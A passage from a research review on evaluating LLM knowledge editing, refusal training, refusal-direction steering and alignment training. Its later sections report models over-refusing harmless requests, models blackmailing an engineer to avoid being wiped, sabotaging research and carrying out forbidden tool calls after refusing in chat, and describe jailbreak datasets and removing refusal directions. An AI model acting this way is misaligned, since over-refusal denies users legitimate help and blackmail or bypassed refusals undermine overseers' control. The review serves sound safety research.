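The harder questions explain little of the drop, which was nearly as large on ZsRE, an older question set. Averaged over editors and three models, scores fell from 0.956 under usual scoring to 0.389 under realistic scoring on QAEdit, and from 0.956 to 0.438 on ZsRE. On CounterFact, a standard set of false facts for models to learn, the average fell from 0.965 to 0.557. All six editors in the table scored above 0.92 under usual scoring, which hid the differences between them.

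The researchers then changed the parts of the scoring separately, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8b. Their results can be arranged in rows, each adding one change to the row above.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.908 | 0.998 |
| With task instructions | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.838 | 0.412 |
| Without teacher forcing | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.592 | 0.036 |
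| Judge in place of word matching | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.482 | 0.003 |
| Model decides when to stop | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.108 | 0.000 |

For every editor except GRACE, the largest drop came from no longer supplying the answer's length, though the size of each drop depends on the order of the changes. Without task instructions, removing teacher forcing did not lower FT-M's score, but no longer supplying the length, so that the model had to end the answer itself, lowered it from 1.000 to 0.202.

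Many of the longer answers began correctly and then went wrong. Some kept repeating the answer. One included the claim that April Fools' Day "ends at noon on April 2nd", where the old test would have scored only the correct "April 1st". Such a model has arguably learned the fact but not how to stop, so the last row understates how often the edit worked. Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse of both GRACE and WISE mainly to errors after a correct answer. That fits WISE, but GRACE had already lost most of its score when the instructions changed the prompt, before the stopping rule changed.

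Making many edits to one model was much harder. After 1,000 consecutive edits on QAEdit, average efficacy under realistic scoring was 9.3%. FT-M accounted for most of that, averaging 40.5%.

### Adding context before the edited prompt

In real use, an edited fact usually comes up in the middle of a conversation. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, tested edits in context by placing a sentence before the edit prompt. For example, if an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, the added sentence might be a question about the iPhone. They counted an edit as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens included the new answer and left out the old one.

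The table gives success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits. General ability is the average score on five unrelated benchmarks, and was 49.9 before editing. EMMET is a relative of MEMIT, and CoRE is the researchers' own method.

| Editor | No context | Old answer in context | Related word in context | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 47.1 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 78.0 | 90.5 | 7.4 |
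| CoRE | 92.4 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 47.6 |

MEMIT kept about half of its success rate when the context named the old answer, and 80% when the context used a related word. EMMET seems the most robust, but its edits had ruined the model for other purposes. A model that always repeats the new answer would pass a context test, so the test also needs a check on unrelated abilities.

The related words overstate the drop to expect in ordinary conversation, because Park and colleagues chose the rule for selecting them partly for lowering MEMIT's success the most. In a preliminary comparison, rare related words lowered MEMIT's success rate to 72.7%, but common ones only to 88.0%. The strict scoring also adds to the drop. When the researchers checked only the first 10 tokens instead of 50, MEMIT succeeded 86.5% of the time with the related words, so in many of the failures the old answer probably appeared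 after those 10 tokens. Moving the same contexts into the user's message lowered that figure to 73.9%, while random sentences in the same place gave 87.4%.

CoRE improves on MEMIT by including the subject, the old answer and the new answer in the contexts it uses to compute an edit, and by penalising differences between the model's activations across those contexts. The test with the old answer therefore resembles the contexts used to compute the edit. The related words do not appear in those contexts, yet CoRE's advantage was slightly larger with them, at 10.4 points compared with 9.0 with the old answer. This suggests that CoRE's edits do more than make the model ignore a few particular words.

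### Negating the edited sentence

A successfully edited model should also avoid the new answer when the prompt is negated. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English. When asked to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the models still tended to answer "English". The researchers also did the reverse, editing with the negated sentence and testing with the positive one. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the target word after 2,000 edits with MEMIT.

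| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that editors mostly link the subject's name to the target word, regardless of the words between them. This is plausible because the editing criterion acts on the activation at the end of the name. They also say that all nine editors they tested collapsed on all four datasets, but the Wiki-Counterfact results don't support that, because all nine gave the target word less than 10% of the time after "is not".

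The negated prompt is also an ambiguous test. A model that retained French as Darrieux's mother tongue could correctly answer that it was "not English". This answer shows that the model has not fully adopted the new fact, but either a shallow link or surviving old knowledge could produce it. Unedited language models also often mishandle "not", which makes the source of the error harder to identify.

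In a second test that avoids this ambiguity, the researchers asked the model whether a statement of the new fact was true or false. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the target word 93.4% of the time on Multi-CounterFact but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. On MQuAKE, the figures were 69.9% and 14.9%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the edited model often answered from its old knowledge on these facts.

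### Choosing between the old and new answers

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "surface compliance" for models that write the new answer but don't pick it from a list. The test asks the model to choose between its original answer and the new one, and some versions add an "uncertain" option. The paper compares three recent editors after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The figures are percentages.

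| Test | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 45.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 89.9 |
| Free writing, exact match | 18.1 | 78.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 |
| Free writing, judge | 34.0 | 84.4 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Choosing the new answer | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |

The drops under free writing should be read against the unedited model's scores, since that model already scored 45.7% with teacher forcing. AlphaEdit gained 50 points over the unedited model with teacher forcing and 60 with exact matching of free text, while UltraEdit gained 44 and 40. Here, teacher forcing inflated the scores much more than the gains.

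The editors differ more clearly on the multiple-choice test. AlphaEdit retained 91% of its teacher-forced gain, RLEdit 17% and UltraEdit 8%. The paper's discussion puts RLEdit and UltraEdit below the unedited model, while these figures put them slightly above it. Either way, they lost nearly all of their gains. As with unlearning, changing the answer format revealed a failure that was not visible with the usual questions.

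Gu and colleagues also gave the models a passage supporting the old answer. AlphaEdit's rate of choosing the new answer fell from 79.4% to 5.9%, lower than the unedited model's 14.0% with the same passage. Gu and colleagues interpret this sensitivity as a sign of fragile memory. But users often want a model to answer from the passage it is given, so this result is weaker evidence of a failed edit than the test without a passage.

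Replacing an edited fact proved harder than editing it the first time. The researchers taught the models 1,000 facts, then contradictory versions of them, then the first versions again. With AlphaEdit, the rate of correct answers was 79.4% after the first round and 56.8% after the third.

### Specificity measured against the wrong answers

Specificity scores should measure whether an edit changed anything else, but researchers often compare the edited model's answers with the dataset's instead of with the model's own answers before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with only about 33% of the ZsRE answers before any editing. Under teacher forcing, it scored 40.6% on the questions where it agreed and 37.6% on the others, so the score hardly depended on whether the model knew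 the answer. Teacher forcing supplies the earlier words of the dataset's answer, and after "Massachusetts", "Institute of Technology" is an easy guess for almost any question.

They then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT while varying λ, the weight on protecting unrelated text. For comparison, they measured how often the most likely next token after an unrelated question stayed the same.

| Protection (λ) | Usual specificity score | Same most likely token |
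|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 38.5 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 39.4 | 82.6% |
| 15,000 (standard) | 43.4 | 43.6% |
| 150 | 42.9 | 29.4% |

The usual score rose slightly while the model's behaviour changed more and more. The choice of measure can also reverse which method looks better. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on the usual score, 45.3 to 43.3, but kept the same most likely token on 32.6% of questions, compared with 46.0% for MEMIT.

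Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model before and after the edit. One of their measures takes the k most likely next tokens in each version and reports the share they have in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S_k(\text{before}) \cap S_k(\text{after})|}{k}$$

Measures of this kind ranked ten editors much more consistently across two datasets than the usual scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 compared with 0.10.

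Part of the case for the new measures is circular, however, because it rests on how closely they follow the size of Δkⱼ, the disturbance that MEMIT is designed to minimise. This shows that the measures are sensitive to MEMIT's criterion, which is only a proxy for harm. A change in the first token can be harmless, as when a model starts its answer with "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts". The consistent rankings are better evidence, because they don't depend on MEMIT's criterion.

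### Editors judged by free writing

Some newer work treats free writing as a main measure of success. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) introduces GLIME, an editor for long sequences of edits. As GLIME trains the model on each new fact, it also trains the model to prefer better answers to unrelated requests. It revisits earlier edits and keeps new weight changes at right angles to the directions those edits used.

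The researchers made all the edits, one at a time, and then scored the model with and without teacher forcing. The last column gives the score without teacher forcing divided by the score with it. This ratio only approximates the share of the improvement retained without teacher forcing, because the scores are not measured as gains over the unedited model.

| Model and dataset | Editor | Teacher forcing | Free writing | Ratio |
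|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, MQuAKE | GLIME | 0.937 | 0.830 | 0.89 |
| | AlphaEdit | 0.912 | 0.604 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5, MQuAKE | GLIME | 0.958 | 0.772 | 0.81 |
| | AlphaEdit | 0.986 | 0.201 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1, ZsRE | GLIME | 0.915 | 0.670 | 0.73 |
| | AlphaEdit | 0.882 | 0.538 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5, ZsRE | GLIME | 0.948 | 0.417 | 0.44 |
| | AlphaEdit | 0.984 | 0.354 | 0.36 |

AlphaEdit beats GLIME in both Qwen comparisons with teacher forcing, but GLIME wins all four comparisons in free writing, so the scoring rule changes which method looks better. GLIME's advantage is much smaller on ZsRE, where it also preserves unrelated answers slightly less well than AlphaEdit.

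A test on the edit prompt alone can miss a large effect, as one of the paper's ablations shows. Removing the preference training barely changed GLIME's efficacy in free writing on MQuAKE, which went from 0.830 to 0.826, but it cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts from 0.633 to 0.014. A developer who looked only at efficacy would have seen almost no reason to keep the preference training.

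Models edited with GLIME still often fail to use an edited fact as one step in a longer chain of reasoning. On questions that require this, Llama-3.1 answered 18.4% correctly after editing with GLIME and 7.9% after editing with AlphaEdit.

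## Refusal training and refusal directions on new requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests, so researchers also check for over-refusal. The most informative checks use harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones used in training, because a model that has learned only what the harmful requests look like will refuse the harmless ones too.

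### Training on the requests a model gets wrong

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) uses a model's own answers both to choose the harmful requests for refusal training and to supply the safe replies. The researchers started with 5,000 attack prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts that disguise harmful requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each prompt 64 times, and three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful. For 2,388 of the prompts, some answers were harmful and some were not. The researchers took the half of these with the highest share of harmful answers and trained the model to give one of its own safe answers to each.

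For comparison, they trained other copies on a random half of the same prompts or on an equal number of ordinary harmless prompts. In two other "mixed" versions, they alternated the attack prompts with harmless prompts that look like attacks and have helpful answers. The table gives percentages for the 8B model. WildGuardMix is a second dataset, from a team that shares members with WildJailbreak's.

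| Training data | Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | Attacks that succeed, WildGuardMix | Attack-like harmless requests refused, WildJailbreak | Attack-like harmless requests refused, WildGuardMix | Ordinary harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8 | 4.7 | 32.4 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 0.3 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 32.0 |
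| Random half | 3.1 | 0.9 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1 | 2.9 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 16.7 |

Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 11.5% to 2.1–3.1%, and the improvement held on the second dataset. But refusal of harmless requests that look like attacks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%. Training on ordinary harmless prompts raised it only to 28–32%, so most of the increase came from the attack data. The model seems to have learned to refuse anything that looks like an attack. Testing on attack prompts alone, however many, could not have revealed this, because a model would refuse them whether it recognised the harm or only the style of an attack.

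Given 100 harmful and 100 harmless attack-like requests from WildJailbreak, the model trained on the hardest half would give about 9 fewer harmful answers than the original but wrongly refuse about 61 more requests. It is better overall only if one harmful answer is at least 6.5 times as bad as one wrong refusal. For the mixed version with a random half, the threshold is 2.1. Real users send far more harmless requests than attacks, which would raise both thresholds.

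Mixing in harmless prompts cut over-refusal to 30–51%. The added prompts came from the same collection as the WildJailbreak over-refusal test, which made that test in-distribution, so WildGuardMix is the better check. Mixing lowered refusals on WildGuardMix by 29 points with the hardest half and 35 with the random half, compared with 35 and 49 points on WildJailbreak, so 71–84% of the improvement carried over.

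The safety gain carried over less well. On WildGuardMix, the mixed versions had attack success rates of 2.9% and 4.4%, compared with 3.2% before training. The paper says the mixed versions stayed well below the original model on every safety test, which doesn't fit these figures. The low starting rate left little room for improvement, though. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the mixed versions cut the WildGuardMix rate from 6.5% to 1.8% and 3.8%.

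All of these tests use scorers that also helped select the training data. The same three judges selected the training prompts and safe answers and decided which attacks succeeded. One of them, WildGuard, also selected the helpful answers and counted the wrong refusals. An error the judges shared would therefore affect both the training data and the score.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had already found that refusal rates on direct requests did not carry over to reworded ones, and that adding rewordings to the training data helped but also increased over-refusal somewhat.

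### Harmful prompts from one dataset, harmless from another

To compute a refusal direction, researchers need two sets of prompts. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took 128 harmful instructions from four safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. At each layer, and at each of the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, they computed

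$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} a(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} a(x)$$

where H is the harmful set, B the harmless set and a(x) the model's activations on prompt x. They used 32 more prompts of each kind to choose the version of r with the strongest effect on refusals and little effect on anything else. In 13 open chat models, removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

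Researchers still use this method. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) contrasts 450 prompts from the safety benchmark AdvBench with 450 from Alpaca, and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reuses the original datasets and sample sizes.

The two datasets have no questions in common, unlike the two sides of the A/B pairs behind the Llama 2 vectors. So r includes any average difference between the datasets, including differences in topic, prompt length, the share of commands and questions, and the habits of the people or models who wrote the prompts.

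These differences can be enough to tell the datasets apart. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of several models to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. On new prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98%. A simple program that counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model, mostly scored above 95%. The Llama-3.1-8B classifier, trained on Alpaca and one malicious dataset, recognised only 29% and 42% of harmful prompts from two other datasets. With a different malicious dataset in training, it recognised 8% and 15%.

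They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent, while keeping the grammar and length. The Llama classifier, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, correctly labelled only 21% of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o paraphrased them to remove the original phrasing, it labelled 96% correctly. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 40–80% of safe questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

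Adding r changes whether a model refuses, so r cannot consist only of differences in style. A classifier's direction is also not the same as r. But the experiment shows that the kinds of dataset used to compute r differ in much more than whether a model refuses the requests in them.

One remedy is to compare harmful prompts only with other harmful prompts. *ALTSTEER* (2026) subtracts the average activations on harmful prompts the model answers from those on harmful prompts it refuses, which should cancel much of what harmful prompts have in common. It may not cancel everything, because the prompts the model answers could be milder or about different subjects.

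Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared several such contrasts in Gemma-2-9B. The usual kind of direction is computed from refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. It had an average cosine of only 0.47 with the direction from refused and answered harmful prompts, and a cosine of about 0.10 with the direction from refused and answered harmless prompts. Both figures should have been much higher if the usual direction represented refusal in general, so it seems to depend heavily on the contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

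### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. Joad and colleagues built 11 directions from categories such as help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, requests that leave out necessary information, and requests for something the model cannot do. They built each direction from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. All but one category shared a pool of harmless prompts, so differences between those directions come from the prompts the model should decline.

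Directions from separate samples of the same category were almost identical, with average cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99. Directions from different categories varied much more.

| Categories compared in Gemma-2-9B | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Help with crimes and hate speech | 0.92 |
| Help with crimes and unqualified advice | 0.80 |
| General safety and unsupported requests | 0.30 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
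| Over-refusal and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

A researcher who tested a direction only on new samples from its own category would have found it extremely stable.

The dataset alone does not explain the differences between directions. The safety direction from a dataset called CoCoNot was closer to the crime direction from another dataset (0.89) than to CoCoNot's own direction for incomplete requests (0.55). Topics did not separate the categories either, because each category covered many subjects. A language model also rewrote the prompts used to build a direction, keeping their subject but inviting another kind of refusal. Rebuilding the direction from prompts rewritten from safety to capability raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three of the other five rewrites had the intended effect to a smaller degree and two did not have it,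 so the results partly support the claim that these directions track the reason for refusing.

The 11 directions nevertheless had similar effects on how often the model refused. The test set contained both harmful and harmless requests, with equal numbers that the original model had refused and answered. At full strength in Gemma, every direction raised refusal of harmful requests to 92–100% and of harmless ones to 93–100%. All 11 would therefore score well on a test that used only harmful requests. The model gave different reasons for refusing, depending on the direction. With the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, all its refusals cited its own limitations, while with the crime direction 88% cited safety or ethics.

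Some of the similarity arises because the steering was so strong that the model refused almost everything. At a tenth of that strength, it refused 89–97% of the harmful requests and 20–29% of the harmless ones. The figures for harmless requests are hard to interpret because they are below the 50% that the unsteered model should refuse on this set by design.

Over-refusal may also vary with the task. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B legitimate tasks involving sensitive text, such as translating an alarming question or judging its sentiment. The directions for wrong and correct refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41. Removing the general refusal direction cut wrong refusals from 55% to 25%, but correct refusals fell further, from 65% to 20%. A method that steered differently for each task did better on both measures, eliminating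 wrong refusals and leaving correct ones at 30%, but the model still lost more than half of its correct refusals. The main dataset contained only 48 wrong refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, so these results are limited evidence about tasks in general.

### Low-resource languages

In 2025, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported that a refusal direction computed in one language works in others, provided the model refuses reliably in the source language. Of their 14 languages, only Yoruba clearly had few digital resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using machine translations of the same harmful and harmless prompts. Ivanova tested only one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

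Before any intervention, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction sharply lowered compliance in the other three languages, to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The Bashkir and Tajik rates were still far above the original 5% in English.

Ivanova also computed a direction in each language and removed it while testing all four. Compliance after removal is a misleading score here. The Tajik direction gives 92% on Tajik requests, which looks like a strong effect until we notice that the rate was 92% to begin with. Ivanova therefore corrects for the starting point:

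$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here c is the compliance rate, so Δ is the share of the original refusals that disappeared. A negative value means that refusals increased.

| Direction from | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100% | 81% | 89% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 94% | 13% | 56% |
| Bashkir | 1% | 25% | −130% | −91% |
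| Tajik | 30% | 63% | 6% | 0% |

Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusals in any language. The table supports this for Bashkir, but the Tajik direction removed 63% of refusals in Belarusian. The Belarusian direction removed only 56% in Tajik, which Ivanova counts as successful transfer. The figures for Bashkir and Tajik requests are imprecise because the model rarely refused in those languages. The 95% interval for the Tajik direction on Tajik requests runs from about −26% to 26%.

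The weak results for Bashkir and Tajik are plausibly due to how the directions were computed. The model answers most of the harmful prompts in these languages as well as most of the harmless ones, so the difference between the average activations for the two sets contains little refusal. The choice of layer may also matter, since the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at layers later than the one Ivanova used. Translation quality is also uncertain, particularly for Bashkir, which the reviewers knew least well.

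### Steering against over-refusal

Steering can also aim to reduce over-refusal, and it must then preserve correct refusals. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé divide specificity, the requirement that steering change only its target, into three parts. General specificity means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means preserving a closely related behaviour, here the refusal of harmful requests. Robust specificity means preserving that behaviour when the requests change, for instance when someone disguises them.

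They tested five steering methods on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. To protect correct refusals, they gave four of the methods examples of the model refusing harmful requests. The fifth method removes the part of the over-refusal direction that overlaps with the direction for correct refusals. The table shows results before and after steering with the difference-in-means method. An answer counts as safe if a separate judge model classifies it as harmless.

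| Model | Harmless requests answered, same source | Harmless requests answered, new source | Safe answers, direct harmful requests | Safe answers, disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 43% → 58% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 52% → 86% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 64% → 95% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 35% → 54% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

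The intended improvement carried over to harmless requests from a new source, and in three of the four models the gain was at least as large as on the original source. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although one method caused a large drop on exam questions in Qwen. Safety changed little in most cases on direct harmful requests, but on disguised ones it fell by 5 to 30 percentage points across all methods and models. The method that separates the two directions did comparatively well, but safety still fell by 9 to 25 points.

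Testing on direct requests revealed so little partly because of how Goyal and Daumé tuned the methods. They chose the steering strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests on a validation set, whose harmful requests were direct ones from the benchmark they later used for testing. The direct requests in the test were therefore new items of a kind already used in tuning. Neither the training examples nor the tuning covered disguised requests. Disguised requests also lay closer to harmless ones in the models' activations than direct requests did, so a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests could easily encourage it to answer disguised ones too.

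## Alignment training on scenarios that resemble the test

Most refusal tests score a single answer to a single request. Developers also want to know what a model does when it works alone with tools and finds that misconduct would help it reach its goal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test of this in 2025 and later trained two of its models on scenarios much like those in the test. It kept a broader assessment out of the training, so we can compare results on the test with results on that assessment.

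### Blackmail as a test case

In the best-known scenario of Anthropic's agentic misalignment test, a model handles email for an organisation and has instructions to serve American interests. It reads that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object openly or threaten to expose him. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Researchers call such a scenario a honeypot because it offers the model a tempting chance to misbehave.

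Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a longer technical account of the same work in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trace the behaviour mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. They suggest that in an unfamiliar scenario with tools, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text and continued the emails as a dramatic story about an AI. This explanation fits their finding that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

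### Training on near copies of the test

The researchers first tried training on scenarios with the same structure as the test, in which the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They had Claude write tens of thousands of these scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them.

Next they improved the answers by giving the model an extra instruction to consider ethics and openness while generating them, then deleting it before training. The model made the same safe choices as before but was more likely to explain them. The table shows the average rate of misconduct on three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). The last row is for a different kind of data, in which the model advises a user.

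| Additional training data | Tokens | Misconduct on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near copies, safe choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, safe choices with better reasons | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set reduced misconduct by only a third, which is surprising because every transcript in it showed the model declining an offer much like the one in the test. Adding reasons worked far better, and judged by the honeypots alone, the 85-million-token set appears to solve the problem.

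Training on near copies brought no improvement on the held-out assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did improve on it, and had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour among the models compared. The advice data therefore works as a positive control, like the explicit prompt in a test of personality steering, because it shows that the assessment can detect an improvement. Kutasov and colleagues give no figures for the assessment in their text, so we can't calculate a share retained.

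Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near copies of the test scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone on the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models. The models also differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment on Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. They don't object to it for narrow faults. To stop one known jailbreak, it is sensible to train and test on that jailbreak. They treat blackmail differently because they take it to be a symptom of a broader failure.

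### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one transcript, a power grid's rules require human approval before any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of capacity, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The grid's security architect asks whether to raise the limit. Claude declines to choose a number, asks what caused the accident that led to the rule, and suggests allowing automatic action only where it is easy to reverse.

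In a final step, Claude rewrote each answer to match the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, misconduct on the honeypots was 19%, close to the 22% before training. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised misconduct only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. So the quality of the answers accounted for nearly all of the effect.

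The advice data differs from the honeypot tests in format and in the model's role, since it contains no autonomous work and no threat to the model. But it is not fully independent of those tests. The researchers generated it starting from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. They also compared many datasets by their honeypot scores, so the honeypots were used to develop the intervention as well as to test it. Luck in that search could have affected the ranking of the best datasets, but it could hardly explain a fall from 22% to 1%.

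### Documents, stories and unused tools

Some other training data resembled the test even less. The researchers trained models on documents about the constitution, styled as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not target blackmail or the other honeypots. In one experiment, 14 million tokens of stories were enough to reduce misconduct significantly.

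Larger collections lowered the blackmail rate more. A set of over 300 million tokens, mostly documents with some stories, reduced it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. A large set that emphasized positive stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories that modelled good mental health (about 30 million tokens) cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

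These figures are not directly comparable with those for the advice data, because they cover only blackmail, in models that started with much higher rates. Still, training on the documents took far more text and produced a smaller proportional reduction. However, models that had an advantage before later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, kept it on both the honeypots and a lighter version of the held-out assessment.

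The researchers also varied the reinforcement learning settings, which originally contained little besides a user's harmful request. They added tool descriptions and more elaborate instructions but left the request unchanged. The model never needed the tools, but its honeypot scores improved somewhat faster than with the original settings. The honeypots also include tools, so this change made the training slightly more like the test, though much less so than copying a plot would.

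### Refusing in chat and acting through tools

Chat-based safety training can leave a similar gap in refusals. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira report that models sometimes refuse a request in words but make the forbidden tool call anyway, for instance by querying a database of patient records. A scorer that reads only the text would count this as a refusal. They also cite an experiment in which a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful goals, although the model refused the same requests in chat. People had reworded the prompts for the agent, so the tools may not explain all the difference.

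*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids that problem by using identical prompts with and without tools. Violations rose substantially when the model had tools it could run, even on prompts it consistently refused in text.

A simple count of violations mixes this failure with another one, because some models refuse little in the first place. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) therefore considers only the requests that a model refused in chat:

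$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{refused in chat, but carried out with tools}}{\text{refused in chat}}$$

Suppose one model refuses 90 of 100 requests in chat but carries out 9 of those 90 with tools, while another refuses 20 and carries out 10 of them. The counts are almost the same, but the divergence is 10% of the refused requests for the first model and 50% for the second. The benchmark applies this measure to 2,304 prompts in four high-stakes fields and uses fixed rules to recognise 20 forbidden actions, so no judge model has to decide whether a violation occurred. Its results also show that models that refuse a request in text do not reliably refuse it when they have tools.

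Alignment data doesn't have to include tool use to reduce misconduct in scenarios with tools. The advice data consisted entirely of chat and still almost eliminated it. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the data worked because it taught ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. They haven't established the mechanism, though, and a refusal in chat may teach a much narrower lesson than a page of careful advice.

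### Why safe behaviour may be harder to transfer

Poor training may not fully explain why safe behaviour fails to generalize across tasks. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than competent behaviour does. If a drone's target moves by a metre, the direct route to it hardly changes. But if a no-fly zone lies in between, the same move could switch the best route from the left of the zone to the right.

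They measure this sensitivity with a Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the correct behaviour K per unit of change in the task Q:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \neq Q_2} \frac{\lVert K(Q_1) - K(Q_2)\rVert}{\lVert Q_1 - Q_2\rVert}$$

A high value makes it harder to work out the right behaviour for a new task from examples of similar ones. For a class of simple control problems, they prove that

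$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,(2 + 4\lVert B\rVert^2 \lVert R^{-1}\rVert)}\ \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

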